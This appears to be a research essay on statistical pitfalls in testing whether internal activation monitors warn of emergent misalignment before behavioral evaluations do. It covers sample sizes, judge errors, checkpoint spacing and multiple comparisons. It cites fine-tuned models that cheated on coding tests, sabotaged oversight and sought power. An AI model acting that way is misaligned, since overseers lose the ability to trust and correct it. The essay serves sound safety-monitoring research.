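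A behavioral metric can also be continuous. When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends recording the probability the model assigns to it instead of sampling. In an example where question difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, this cuts the variance by two thirds, the same reduction as sampling infinitely many answers to each question. Comparing a probe with sampled answers therefore changes both whether the measurement is internal and whether it is continuous. A study that also reports answer probabilities can separate these two effects.

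### The chance of seeing at least one case

If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, all n answers are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. So

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the true rate of harmful answers is 0.5%, a sample of 100 answers has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the harmful rate when all n sampled answers are harmless. The highest rate p that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without complications.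 By this rule, 100 harmless answers are compatible with a harmful rate of up to 3%, and 600 with a rate of up to 0.5%.

### A lead of +157 or −199 steps

In the simulated run, the true lead is zero. The internal onset is defined here as the step at which the score has covered 10% of its rise, which is step 780. The behavioral onset is the step at which a test has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful answer, so it depends on the number of answers sampled per checkpoint, even when the training and the internal score are identical. With 20 answers, the harmful rate must be 13.9%, which the model reaches at step 937, so the internal signal leads by 157 steps. With 500 answers, the rate must be only 0.6%, which the model reaches at step 581, so the internal signal lags by 199 steps.

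With about 73 answers the lead happens to be zero, but more sampling doesn't make this rule more accurate. The first sighting comes lower on the curve as the sample grows, so with 5,000 answers the behavioral onset moves to step 350 and the lead to −430. If the experimenter instead dates both onsets at 10% of the rise, which for behavior means a harmful rate of 4%, extra answers only reduce the error. With 500 answers, the 95% interval around a measured rate of 4% runs from 2.3% to 5.7%, and the true rate reaches those values at steps 720 and 821.

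Testing repeatedly lets an experimenter see the first harmful answer even earlier. An experimenter who samples 20 answers every 100 steps has an 80% chance of seeing a harmful answer by step 800. With 500 answers per test, the chance is just over 50% by step 400.

The calculations so far assume that the judge, the model that grades the answers, makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it catches every harmful answer but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A perfectly safe model will then have at least one flagged answer in 18% of tests with 20 answers and in 99% of tests with 500. With the larger sample, a rule that raises an alarm after one flag will do so at almost every checkpoint, including those before training has changed anything. To keep false alarms to about one safe checkpoint in a thousand, the rule must require at least 3 flags out of 20 answers or 14 out of 500.

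| Answers per checkpoint | Onset, perfect judge | Lead | Flags required, imperfect judge | Onset, imperfect judge | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 937 | +157 | 3 | 1,079 | +299 |
| 500 | 581 | −199 | 14 | 753 | −27 |

Judge errors delay the measured behavioral onset in both cases, and they matter most when the behavior is rarer than the errors. To tell a model with a 0.5% harmful rate from a safe one, a judge with 5% false positive and false negative rates would have to grade about 5,400 answers, instead of the 600 needed without errors.

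### The toxic-persona experiment

The toxic-persona experiment of Wang and colleagues is a good case for this arithmetic. They trained models on two series of 6,000-example datasets, one mixing secure and insecure code and the other mixing correct and subtly incorrect health advice. Each model answered 44 prompts, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader rated the answers for malice from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score was the share rated 4 or 5. The team resampled refusals and answers that were garbled, off-topic or absurd. The internal signal was the average change on the same prompts in the toxic-persona latent, which the team chose from 2.1 million latents.

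The latent was already substantially more active at 5% bad data in both series. The misalignment score rose much later:

| Share of bad data | Score, code | Score, health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| 75% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| 100% | 17.7% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues say that misalignment appears between 25% and 75% bad data, and that the score is still 0% where the latent first rises. The 0% score is correct for code, but for health advice, two of the mixtures with less than 25% bad data, probably those with 5% and 10%, scored 0.2%. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), suggests developing such methods into an "early warning system" for use during training.

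The fewer answers a score of 0% is based on, the higher the true rate could be. Two details in the paper suggest about 25 answers per prompt. A footnote attributes a remaining score of 0.1% to a single ambiguous answer, which implies a total between about 670 and 2,000. The paper also reports misaligned shares of 8% and 28% for individual prompts, which match 2 and 7 answers out of 25. At 25 answers per prompt, each model would have 1,100 answers, and by the rule of three, a score of 0% would exclude average rates above 0.27% on these prompts. (With 670 answers the limit would be 0.45%, and with 2,000 it would be 0.15%.) A score of 0.2% would be two answers out of 1,100, too few to distinguish from zero. For health advice, whether behavior lagged behind the latent or changed along with it therefore depends on two answers.

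For code, the latent responded when fewer than about 1 in 370 answers were misaligned, which makes it a more sensitive test than a questionnaire with 1,100 answers. But behavior may still have changed. The questionnaire would almost certainly have missed a misalignment rate of 1 in 10,000, and the latent may have been responding to a tendency of that size.

Wang and colleagues also ran a broader set of 179 prompts, with separate scores for behaviors such as power-seeking, hallucination and avoiding oversight. On the code mixtures, these scores mostly followed the main score, but the rate of vulnerabilities in the model's own code exceeded its baseline first. They infer that narrow misbehavior may emerge slightly before broad misbehavior. The latent's lead over the earliest behavioral test is therefore shorter than its lead over the main score. The fine-tuning data directly teach insecure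 code, so a rise in this rate isn't evidence of broad misalignment, but a developer could use the test for early warning just as easily.

In a related experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as skipping or rewriting the tests meant to check the code. The resulting model scored 0% on the main evaluation, but the latent was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest answers. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of an early warning. However, the same model did substantially worse on three other behavioral tests, for pretending to have used tools it lacked, sabotaging oversight, and inventing facts about events after its training data ended. The 44 prompts in the main evaluation mostly covered other things, so thousands more answers to them might still have scored 0%. Better prompts would have helped more here than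 a larger sample.

A developer who monitored only the latent would also have missed some misaligned answers. Some models that the team fine-tuned on human-written data, including harmless data, gave such answers as they became incoherent, and the latent was not very active in these models. The team thinks this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment.

### Answers to the same prompt are not independent

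The 0.27% figure applies only to those 44 prompts. To generalize to other prompts, the experimenter has to account for the similarity between answers to the same prompt. One of Wang and colleagues' models, fine-tuned on ordinary Python functions, had a misalignment score of 2%, but it gave misaligned answers 28% of the time to a question about keeping a neighbor off the lawn. At 25 answers per prompt, about 7 of the model's roughly 22 misaligned answers would come from that one prompt out of 44.

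If a behavior appears on only a few kinds of prompt, the relevant sample size is the number of prompts. If none of 44 prompts produces a misaligned answer, up to 6.6% of comparable prompts could still reliably trigger misalignment. When answers to the same prompt are only partly correlated, sampling m answers per prompt with correlation r multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, compared with independent answers. For 25 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 1,100 answers carry about as much information as 324 independent ones.

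Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group of related questions to the usual formula. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the one from the usual formula. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, cites the threefold figure as an effect of repeatedly sampling the same item. Miller measured it on different questions about the same passage, but the same correction applies to repeated answers.

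Adding prompts therefore reduces variance more than sampling further answers to the same prompts. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third and six answers cut it by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance, and quadrupling the number cuts it by three quarters.

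A lead-time study usually reuses the same prompts at every checkpoint, so differences between prompts largely cancel when the experimenter tests whether the model's behavior on that set has changed. Those differences add their full uncertainty to any conclusion that the model was still behaving well in general. Internal readings have the same limitation, since a mean over 44 prompts also depends on which prompts were chosen.

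### Measuring rare behavior with fewer answers

Recent work has greatly reduced the compute needed to measure behavioral signals. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much ordinary testing misses, using 313 harmful requests given to five safety-trained models without any attempt to trick them. With greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, it complied at least once with 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The ranking of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B reversed after 1,000 samples per request, which suggests that the ranking of two checkpoints can also depend on the sample size.

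Their remedy is importance sampling. Instead of waiting for the model to produce a harmful answer, they build an unsafe version of it by adding a harmful direction to its activations, sample from that version, and correct for the substitution:

estimated rate = average of [h(x) · P(x under the original model) / P(x under the unsafe version)]

Here x is a sampled answer, P(x) is its probability, and h(x) is 1 if the judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful answer then gets a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. By the rule of three, ordinary sampling would need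 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of producing one harmful answer at that rate.

The method needs access to the model's activations and probabilities, so an outside tester who sees only text can't use it. But anyone computing an internal signal already has that access and could use it for the behavioral test too. Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's errors. It estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, so a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers still produces a rate of about 1% for a safe model. A lead-time study would also have to check that an unsafe version of the model tuned for one checkpoint still works for later ones.

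Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no intent to deceive the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to behavior in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the prompts with the very highest probabilities of eliciting the behavior to forecast what will happen at a larger scale. A search for a single failure is less useful for dating an onset because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. If a search finds a failure at step 900 but not at step 800, the behavior may have become more common, or the search may have been luckier.

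### What a matched budget includes

A fair test of which measurement detects a change first should give both the same total budget, in money or computation. This budget must include the prompts, the tokens the model generates, judge calls, any labels used to train or select a probe, and calibration runs. If the experimenter averages activations over the model's own answers, instead of reading them at the end of the prompt, generating those answers counts toward the internal measurement's budget. The behavioral test can then grade the same answers, which adds only the judge calls.

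Published comparisons tend to include the resources used for each reading but omit those used to develop the signal. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on 136 billion tokens. To find latents that control misalignment, they added 1,000 candidates to the model's activations one at a time and graded the results, then tested the best 40 at 15 strengths each. Even with only one answer to each of the 44 prompts, these 1,600 settings require about 70,000 graded answers, enough to test the behavior of 64 checkpoints in full at 1,100 answers each. The autoencoder can serve many other purposes and the latent can be reused, so it would be unfair to attribute all of this work to one experiment, but a developer who starts from nothing will have to do all of it.

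Suppose one judged answer takes as much of the budget as reading the activations on 20 prompts. An internal score that uses 100 prompts per checkpoint then takes the equivalent of 5 judged answers at each checkpoint. Suppose also that developing the score took the equivalent of 5,000 judged answers, or 250 for each of the 20 checkpoints in one run. If R runs share the development budget, a behavioral test with the same total budget can use 5 + 250/R answers per checkpoint. The table applies these budgets to the simulated run, assuming a perfect judge and again setting the internal onset at step 780.

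| Runs sharing the cost | Answers per checkpoint | Behavioral onset | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 650 | −130 |
| 10 | 30 | 883 | +103 |
| 50 | 10 | 1,061 | +281 |

The internal score is faster than the behavioral test if it is used for four or more runs, and slower otherwise.

### Low cost as an advantage and as a confound

The argument for counting a small sample requirement as a real advantage is that developers have limited resources for monitoring training. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully, or about one harmful answer a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing that behavior at least once, a tester would need three million ordinary samples at every checkpoint. If an activation tracks the same tendency and can be measured with a hundred prompts, it may be the only measurement that is practical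 to make regularly. Requiring equal numbers of samples would hide this advantage.

However, prices can change without any change in the model, so a lead that disappears when judge calls become ten times less expensive can't have been evidence that the internal change came first. The experimenter also usually chooses the behavioral budget, so a study intended to demonstrate a new probe can produce a longer lead just by sampling fewer answers.

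Both arguments are right, but about different claims. A comparison of which measurement gives the earlier warning should account for the resources each one uses, provided that these include development and that the behavioral test uses an efficient method. If the claim is about the order of events inside the model, a difference in resources is a confound. The experimenter should then keep the behavioral threshold at a fixed rate and increase the sample until the estimated onset stops changing. A larger sample makes the estimate in each run more precise, but it can't make up for having too few runs.

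Testing a published lead in this way needn't take much compute if the checkpoints still exist, because only those between the two onsets need heavy sampling. In the simulated run with 20 answers per checkpoint and a checkpoint every 20 steps, the apparent lead of 157 steps covers eight checkpoints. Sampling 500 answers at each would take 4,000 answers in total. About 20 of the 500 answers at the first of these checkpoints, step 780, would be harmful.

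## Checkpoint spacing

If a model tests as harmless at step 750 and harmful at step 1,000, its behavior crossed the threshold somewhere in between, but most studies would record the onset as step 1,000. Statisticians call such an onset interval-censored, because the tests identify only the interval in which it occurred. *Gone with the Record* (2022), a text on event-time data, uses the example of a patient examined at months 0, 2, 5 and 9. If a biomarker is negative at month 2 and positive at month 5, the data show only that the change came after month 2 and no later than month 5.

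A lead time is the difference between two such dates. If both measurements use the same checkpoints, D steps apart, and the recorded onsets are i (internal) and b (behavioral), then the internal signal crossed its threshold between i − D and i, and behavior crossed between b − D and b. So

b − i − D < lead < b − i + D

With checkpoints every 10 steps, a recorded lead of 10 steps could mean a true lead of 0 to 20 steps, and a recorded tie could mean a true lead of −10 to +10. The true lead here is the one the same two tests would give if run at every step, so this uncertainty adds to any error from thresholds or sample sizes.

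Using the same checkpoints for both signals prevents their onsets from switching order. Each onset is recorded at the next checkpoint, so the later one can't end up ahead, though the two can tie. The average lead is also preserved if crossings are equally likely to fall anywhere between two checkpoints. With checkpoints 10 steps apart, a signal that always leads by 4 steps will then tie in 60% of runs and show a lead of 10 in the other 40%, which averages 4. An experimenter who drops the ties as uninformative will report a lead of 10. Counting ties as successes is also misleading, because a signal that always lags by 4 steps ties in 60% of runs too, and so appears to fire "at or before" the behavioral change in most of them.

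### When the two measurements have different spacing

Behavioral tests usually take more computation than internal ones, so it is tempting to run them at fewer checkpoints. On average, a crossing waits half the spacing for the next checkpoint. The behavioral delay therefore grows by half the behavioral spacing and the internal delay by half the internal spacing:

mean spurious lead = (behavioral spacing − internal spacing) / 2

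In the simulated run, where the true lead is zero, both signals reach 10% of their plateaus at step 780. An experimenter who measures the internal score every 50 steps and the harmful-answer rate every 250 will record onsets at steps 800 and 1,000, a lead of 200 steps. If the run had developed 40 steps faster, both onsets would have been recorded at step 750. Across all possible onset times, the recorded lead is 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps equally often, and the average is 100, as the formula predicts. A study of many such runs would find that the internal signal led in 80% of them and never lagged, and adding runs would make this spurious lead look more convincing.

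Cancer trials have the same problem when they measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumor grows or the patient dies. *The Statistical Evaluation of Treatment and Outcomes*, an article on head and neck cancer trials, explains that trials commonly date a progression to the visit that detected it, which overestimates the time to progression. It recommends the same visit schedule for all treatment groups. *Impact of the timing of tumor assessments on median progression-free survival* (Samaille, Moreau Bachelard and colleagues, 2021) looked for the effect in 97 trials, using only the control patients, who received no active cancer drug. The median time to progression was 2.2 months longer for each month's delay in the first scan.

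That is more than late detection should produce, since an extra month between scans delays detection by about half a month on average. *The frequency of assessment of progression in randomized oncology clinical trials* points to another cause: scans are less frequent in trials where the cancer progresses slowly. It found longer times to progression where scans were sparse, but no significant difference in how treated patients compared with controls. This is expected if both groups in a trial follow the same schedule, because progression is then detected late in both.

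When schedules differ, Kapetanakis, Prawitz, Schlichting and colleagues (2019) propose matching them before comparing studies. In a lead-time study, this means discarding every internal reading that has no behavioral reading at the same step. In the simulated run, both onsets then fall on step 1,000, and the spurious lead disappears.

### Checkpoints that thin out during training

Even when both signals are measured at the same checkpoints, the size of the lead can be distorted if checkpoint spacing changes during the run. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800, because models change fastest early in training and storing every step would take too much space. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at steps that double from 1 to 512,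 then at 1,000, 3,000, 13,000 and every 10,000 steps after that. If an internal signal first responds at step 512 and behavior at step 23,000, the recorded lead is 22,488 steps. Each response could have begun at any time after the previous checkpoint, so the true lead could be as short as 12,488 steps but no longer than 22,744, which puts the recorded figure close to the maximum.

An onset can also come before the first checkpoint. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) left out the open model BLOOM because its public checkpoints probably all come after the transition under study. The team trained its own small models instead and saved them each time the number of training tokens doubled, from 500,000 to 256 million, and at even intervals after that.

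In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained six small transformers on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to 50,000 and every 2,000 after that. The internal signal was RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use. RankMe fell to a minimum within about the first 1,000 steps, while accuracy on the hard tasks mostly took thousands of steps to reach 50%, a lead too long for checkpoint spacing to explain. On the easy tasks, Billa found no lead in the larger models and concluded that the two changes happen together, but a lead of less than 100 steps would look the same. One model was already above 50% on a number-comparison task at step 100, the first checkpoint after the start.

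Dating the internal change by a minimum and the behavioral change by a threshold crossing adds a small bias. The lowest reading can come before or after the true minimum, so its timing error roughly averages out, but a threshold crossing is always recorded late. If checkpoints are equally spaced at interval D, the measured lead is on average about D/2 too long.

Billa's longest reported lead, about 49,000 steps, comes from a logical deduction task on the largest Pythia model in the study. RankMe reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. The 49,000 steps appear to run from the recovery to the 24% reading. Accuracy may have started to rise soon after step 10,000, which would make the lead about 9,000 steps. Under the 50% rule that Billa applied to the small models, the lead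 would be 142,000 steps.

### Rules that need several readings in a row

Rules that require a sustained crossing protect against brief fluctuations, but they can add several checkpoints of delay. If a rule needs m readings in a row and the experimenter records the last one, the onset moves back by another m − 1 checkpoints. With m(B) behavioral readings at spacing D(B) and m(I) internal readings at spacing D(I),

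mean spurious lead = (m(B) − ½) · D(B) − (m(I) − ½) · D(I)

If behavior is measured every 250 steps and the internal signal every 50, requiring three behavioral readings but only one internal reading raises the mean spurious lead from 100 steps to 600. Requiring three readings of each still gives a mean spurious lead of 500 steps, because three behavioral readings take much longer to collect.

Recording the first of the three readings removes the extra delay. Billa evidently does this, since an onset at step 100 would otherwise be impossible with checkpoints 100 steps apart. Xu's rule for dating generalization also needs three readings, but the recorded step could be either the first or the third. The difference hardly matters for leads of several thousand steps, but Xu's shortest lead is 200 steps. If evaluations came every 100 steps and Xu recorded the third reading, the rule alone would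 account for the entire 200-step lead.

The first reading is the right one for determining in retrospect which of two changes came first. During training, an observer has to wait for the last reading to know that a crossing will persist, so a comparison of warning times should use the last reading for both signals.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* instead reports the last safe checkpoint, typically between steps 8 and 24, which makes sense for deciding when to stop training. This is one checkpoint before the first unsafe one, so a study that dated behavior by the last safe checkpoint and the internal signal by its first changed reading would make every lead time one checkpoint interval too short.

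### The trait-space monitor

Nghiem and colleagues measured the internal and behavioral signals at the same checkpoints, 10 steps apart, to avoid unequal spacing. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA adapters. Each run made two passes over 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints. The monitor tracks drift along seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each model, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, converts this drift into a predicted misalignment rate.

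The team fitted the monitor on 48 runs with four datasets (insecure code, bad medical advice, compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary math problems) and tested it on 36 runs with three others. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers were misaligned. One test dataset, of number sequences with negative associations, produced no dangerous checkpoints. The other two, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation, produced them in all 24 of their runs. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of these and wrongly flagged 5 safe ones. Monitors built on random or unrelated directions made far more errors.

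The paper doesn't list the lead for each run, but the error counts for each model and dataset, together with the reported means and range, imply these values for the three seeds:

| Model | Risky financial advice | Subtle misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +10, +10, +10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +20, 0, −10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0, 0, 0 | −10, −10, −10 |

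The leads add up to 10 steps over 24 runs, which gives the mean of 0.4.

Nghiem and colleagues report in their introduction that the monitor fired at or before the behavioral crossing in 20 of the 24 runs. This is correct, but the behavioral test also crossed at or before the monitor in 20 runs, because the 16 ties count for both. Reporting the result as 4 runs before, 16 tied and 4 after would favor neither signal. They themselves conclude that the monitor is useful mainly for screening with few resources, not for consistent advance warning.

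The early and late alarms also come in groups. The alarms were early in all three Llama runs on financial advice and late in all three Gemma runs on misinformation, so the 24 runs are closer to eight independent results. If we count each group of three as one result, the 95% interval for the mean lead is about −4 to +5 steps.

### What the null result leaves open

This is good evidence that the monitor, as calibrated, doesn't consistently warn 10 or more steps ahead, but much weaker evidence that the activations don't change before behavior does.

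The 16 ties could hide leads of up to 10 steps. If the monitor always led by 5 steps and crossings fell at random points between checkpoints, about half the runs would show a lead of 10, but only 4 runs showed any lead. However, different seeds of the same model on the same data follow similar paths, so their crossings may not be spread randomly. If the monitor crosses at step 32 and behavior at step 38 in all three seeds, all three tie at step 40. Sampling noise can also move the behavioral onset by a checkpoint, because with 72 scorable answers, a single answer can raise the misaligned share from 5.6% (4 answers) to 6.9% (5 answers).

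Fitting the monitor to the current misalignment rate also made ties more likely, because it trained the random forest to ignore any drift that comes before misalignment. Fitting it to the rate 10 or 20 steps later would be a fairer test, and the calibration runs already contain the data for this.

The scoring treated early warnings as errors. In the table, the five false positives are the flags that made the Llama and Qwen alarms early, and the four misses are the four late alarms. All nine of the monitor's errors are therefore about when a run became dangerous, not whether it did. The team also chose the 6% threshold partly by a score that gives precision more weight than recall, so early flags lowered a threshold's score more than late ones did.

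None of the 12 runs that stayed safe had a false alarm. This suggests the alarm threshold could be lowered below 6% to gain some lead time, without changing the definition of danger. But zero out of 12 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22%, and all 12 runs used the number sequences, which barely changed the activations. The harmless extreme-sports runs would test a lower threshold harder, because they produced much more drift in some models.

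Full fine-tuning was too fast for 10-step checkpoints. The drift, which took about 60 steps to build up with LoRA, leveled off by the first checkpoint after the start. Behavior also changed quickly, with 382 of the 468 checkpoints dangerous, an average of more than 10 of the 13 in each run. In many of these runs, both changes probably happened within the first interval or two, too close together to tell from the checkpoints which came first.

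For longer runs of 626 steps, Nghiem and colleagues also built an alarm that uses the amount of drift, the step number and the ratio of the two. On risky financial advice, it first fired between steps 20 and 100, depending on the model. It missed no dangerous checkpoint, so it never fired late. The paper gives no lead times for these runs, however, so the alarm could have first fired before the first dangerous checkpoint or at it.

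### Denser checkpoints and interval estimates

The simplest way to resolve a tie is to save many checkpoints, test a few to locate the transition, and then return to the rest. LoRA makes this easy because only the adapter needs saving. For Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter of the kind the team used has about 6.8 million weights, or 14 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. Saving an adapter at each of the roughly 120 steps in a run would take about 1.6 gigabytes, a tenth of the space for one copy of the full model. With full fine-tuning, every checkpoint is a full copy, so it makes more sense to save every step only at the start, or to repeat a short stretch of training from an earlier checkpoint with the same data order and optimizer state.

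The experimenter should then take both measurements at every saved step between the last checkpoint where neither signal had crossed and the first where both had. For the 16 tied runs, this adds 144 checkpoints, or about 10,400 answers at 72 each. That is less than a quarter of the number the team used for calibration. But 72 answers per checkpoint are too few to benefit fully from one-step spacing. At a misalignment rate of 6%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. If the rate climbs to 20% over 60 steps, that error is as large as the rise over about 8 steps. The experimenter would need to collect more answers per checkpoint or fit a smooth curve through neighboring checkpoints.

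When closer checkpoints aren't available, the analysis can use the intervals directly. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) describes a standard method, Turnbull's estimator, which finds the distribution that makes the observed intervals most probable. It cuts the scale at every interval's end points and starts by giving each piece an equal share of the probability. It then divides each run among the pieces inside its interval, in proportion to their current shares, and averages the results over all runs to get new shares. It repeats these two steps until the shares stop changing.

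In the monitor's 24 runs, the lead is between −20 and 0 steps for the four late alarms, −10 and +10 for the 16 ties, 0 and +20 for the three measured leads of 10 steps, and +10 and +30 for the one measured lead of 20 steps. The estimator puts 57% of leads between −10 and 0, 37% between 0 and +10, and 6% between +10 and +20. The ties stay in the analysis but count as neither zeros nor successes. The split around zero is very uncertain because it depends on the few runs that didn't tie. Even if all 24 runs were independent, the share of late alarms could be anywhere from about 23% to 87%.

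This calculation is approximate because it treats every lead inside an interval as equally compatible with the result, even though a lead of 1 step is much more likely to produce a tie than a lead of 9. An exact calculation has to model both onsets. *Estimation of the incubation time distribution* (2023) does this for a disease's incubation time, where the dates of infection and first symptoms may both be known only to within an interval.

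## Many probes and multiple comparisons

Experimenters can read activations at every layer of a model, along a direction for any trait, or through tens of thousands of sparse-autoencoder latents per layer. They usually measure behavior with a single metric, such as the share of harmful answers. If they search all the internal signals for the earliest change and compare it with that one metric, they can find a lead where none exists. Noise may push an unrelated probe over its threshold before training has changed anything. Among the probes that do respond to the transition, choosing the earliest favors those whose onset was measured too early by chance.

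### False crossings

Suppose that a probe has a 0.1% chance of crossing its threshold at any one checkpoint when nothing has changed. With 100 independent probes and 10 checkpoints there are 1,000 readings, so

chance of at least one false crossing = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 63%

A single behavioral metric with an equally strict threshold has only 10 readings and a 1% chance of crossing falsely at least once. When at least one probe crosses falsely, the first false crossing comes at about the fifth checkpoint on average. If checkpoints are 50 steps apart and behavior changes at the eleventh, the spurious lead averages about 315 steps.

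A threshold that is strict for one probe can produce too many false crossings to be useful for a large dictionary. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, so a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce about 2,100 false crossings at every checkpoint.

### The earliest of many

Searching many probes can also create an apparent lead even when every probe responds to the real transition. Suppose 100 probes and the behavioral metric all change at the same true step, but noise shifts each probe's measured onset by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 40 steps. Each probe has a 0.62% chance of an onset at least 100 steps (2.5 standard deviations) early, so the chance that at least one of the 100 is that early is 1 − 0.9938^100, or 46%. The earliest onset comes 2.51 standard deviations before the true step on average, so the earliest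 probe appears to lead by about 100 steps.

More runs don't help if the experimenter picks the earliest probe separately for each run, because the average lead stays at 100 steps. The table shows how both effects grow with the number of candidates.

| Candidates searched | Chance of a false crossing in 10 checkpoints | Average head start of the earliest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 steps |
| 10 | 10% | 62 steps |
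| 100 | 63% | 100 steps |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 130 steps |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 154 steps |

If the probes' timing errors are correlated, the head start is smaller. With the same correlation r between every pair, the head start is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 reduces it from 100 steps to 50.

A stricter threshold prevents false crossings but doesn't remove the head start, because all 100 probes responded to the transition and there are no false positives to correct. Testing the winning probe on new runs removes the head start.

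### The dead salmon and the untrained network

A famous example of false crossings comes from neuroscience. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel (a small volume of the scan) for a difference between photographs and rest. At p < 0.001, a threshold many researchers then used without further correction, they found one cluster of active voxels in the brain cavity and another in the spinal column. Both disappeared when the team corrected for the number of tests, even at a lenient 25% error rate. A typical scan of this kind has 130,000 voxels, so at a threshold of p < 0.001, noise alone would make about 130 of them look active.

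*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set to random values. It feeds the network 300 sentences from movie reviews, averages the activations over each sentence, and tests the main directions of variation in each layer for a correlation with whether the review is positive. Without correction, some of these correlations are significant at p < 0.05, although the network has had no training.

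The paper calls this the easy case, because a multiple-comparison correction removes it. In the harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomized network. To detect them, the paper runs the whole analysis on the trained network and again on B networks with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

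With 20 randomized networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. On 1,000 movie-review sentences, a probe for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but it was not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomized versions of the network. Correcting for the number of layers couldn't have revealed this, because the untrained activations do contain information about sentiment. Different words still produce different activations in a random network, and a probe can learn which activations go with good reviews. Probes for parts of speech did perform significantly better on the middle layers of the trained model than on the randomized versions.

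An experimenter may date the internal onset at the first checkpoint where a probe beats chance. A grokking run starts from random weights, so its checkpoint at step 0 is a randomized network. If the probe already beats chance there, this rule puts the onset at step 0 and gives the longest possible lead time. The onset should instead be the first step at which the probe clearly exceeds its accuracy on randomized networks. Ordinary learning could also have caused that rise, so the experimenter still needs control runs.

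A plausible description of a latent doesn't protect against this problem either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, these scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as autoencoders trained on trained transformers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different baseline, an autoencoder whose latent directions stay frozen at random values. A lead-time study could search the latents of this baseline the same way it searches those of its own autoencoder. If the baseline's earliest latent leads by as much, the search is enough to explain the lead.

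### Bonferroni and what it does to an onset

The simplest correction for false crossings is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (Lazic, 2021) gives the example of 15 tests at 5% each, which have a 54% chance of at least one false positive. Dividing the threshold by 15 lowers this chance to 4.9%. For 1,000 probe readings, a 5% overall rate requires an error rate of 0.005% per reading.

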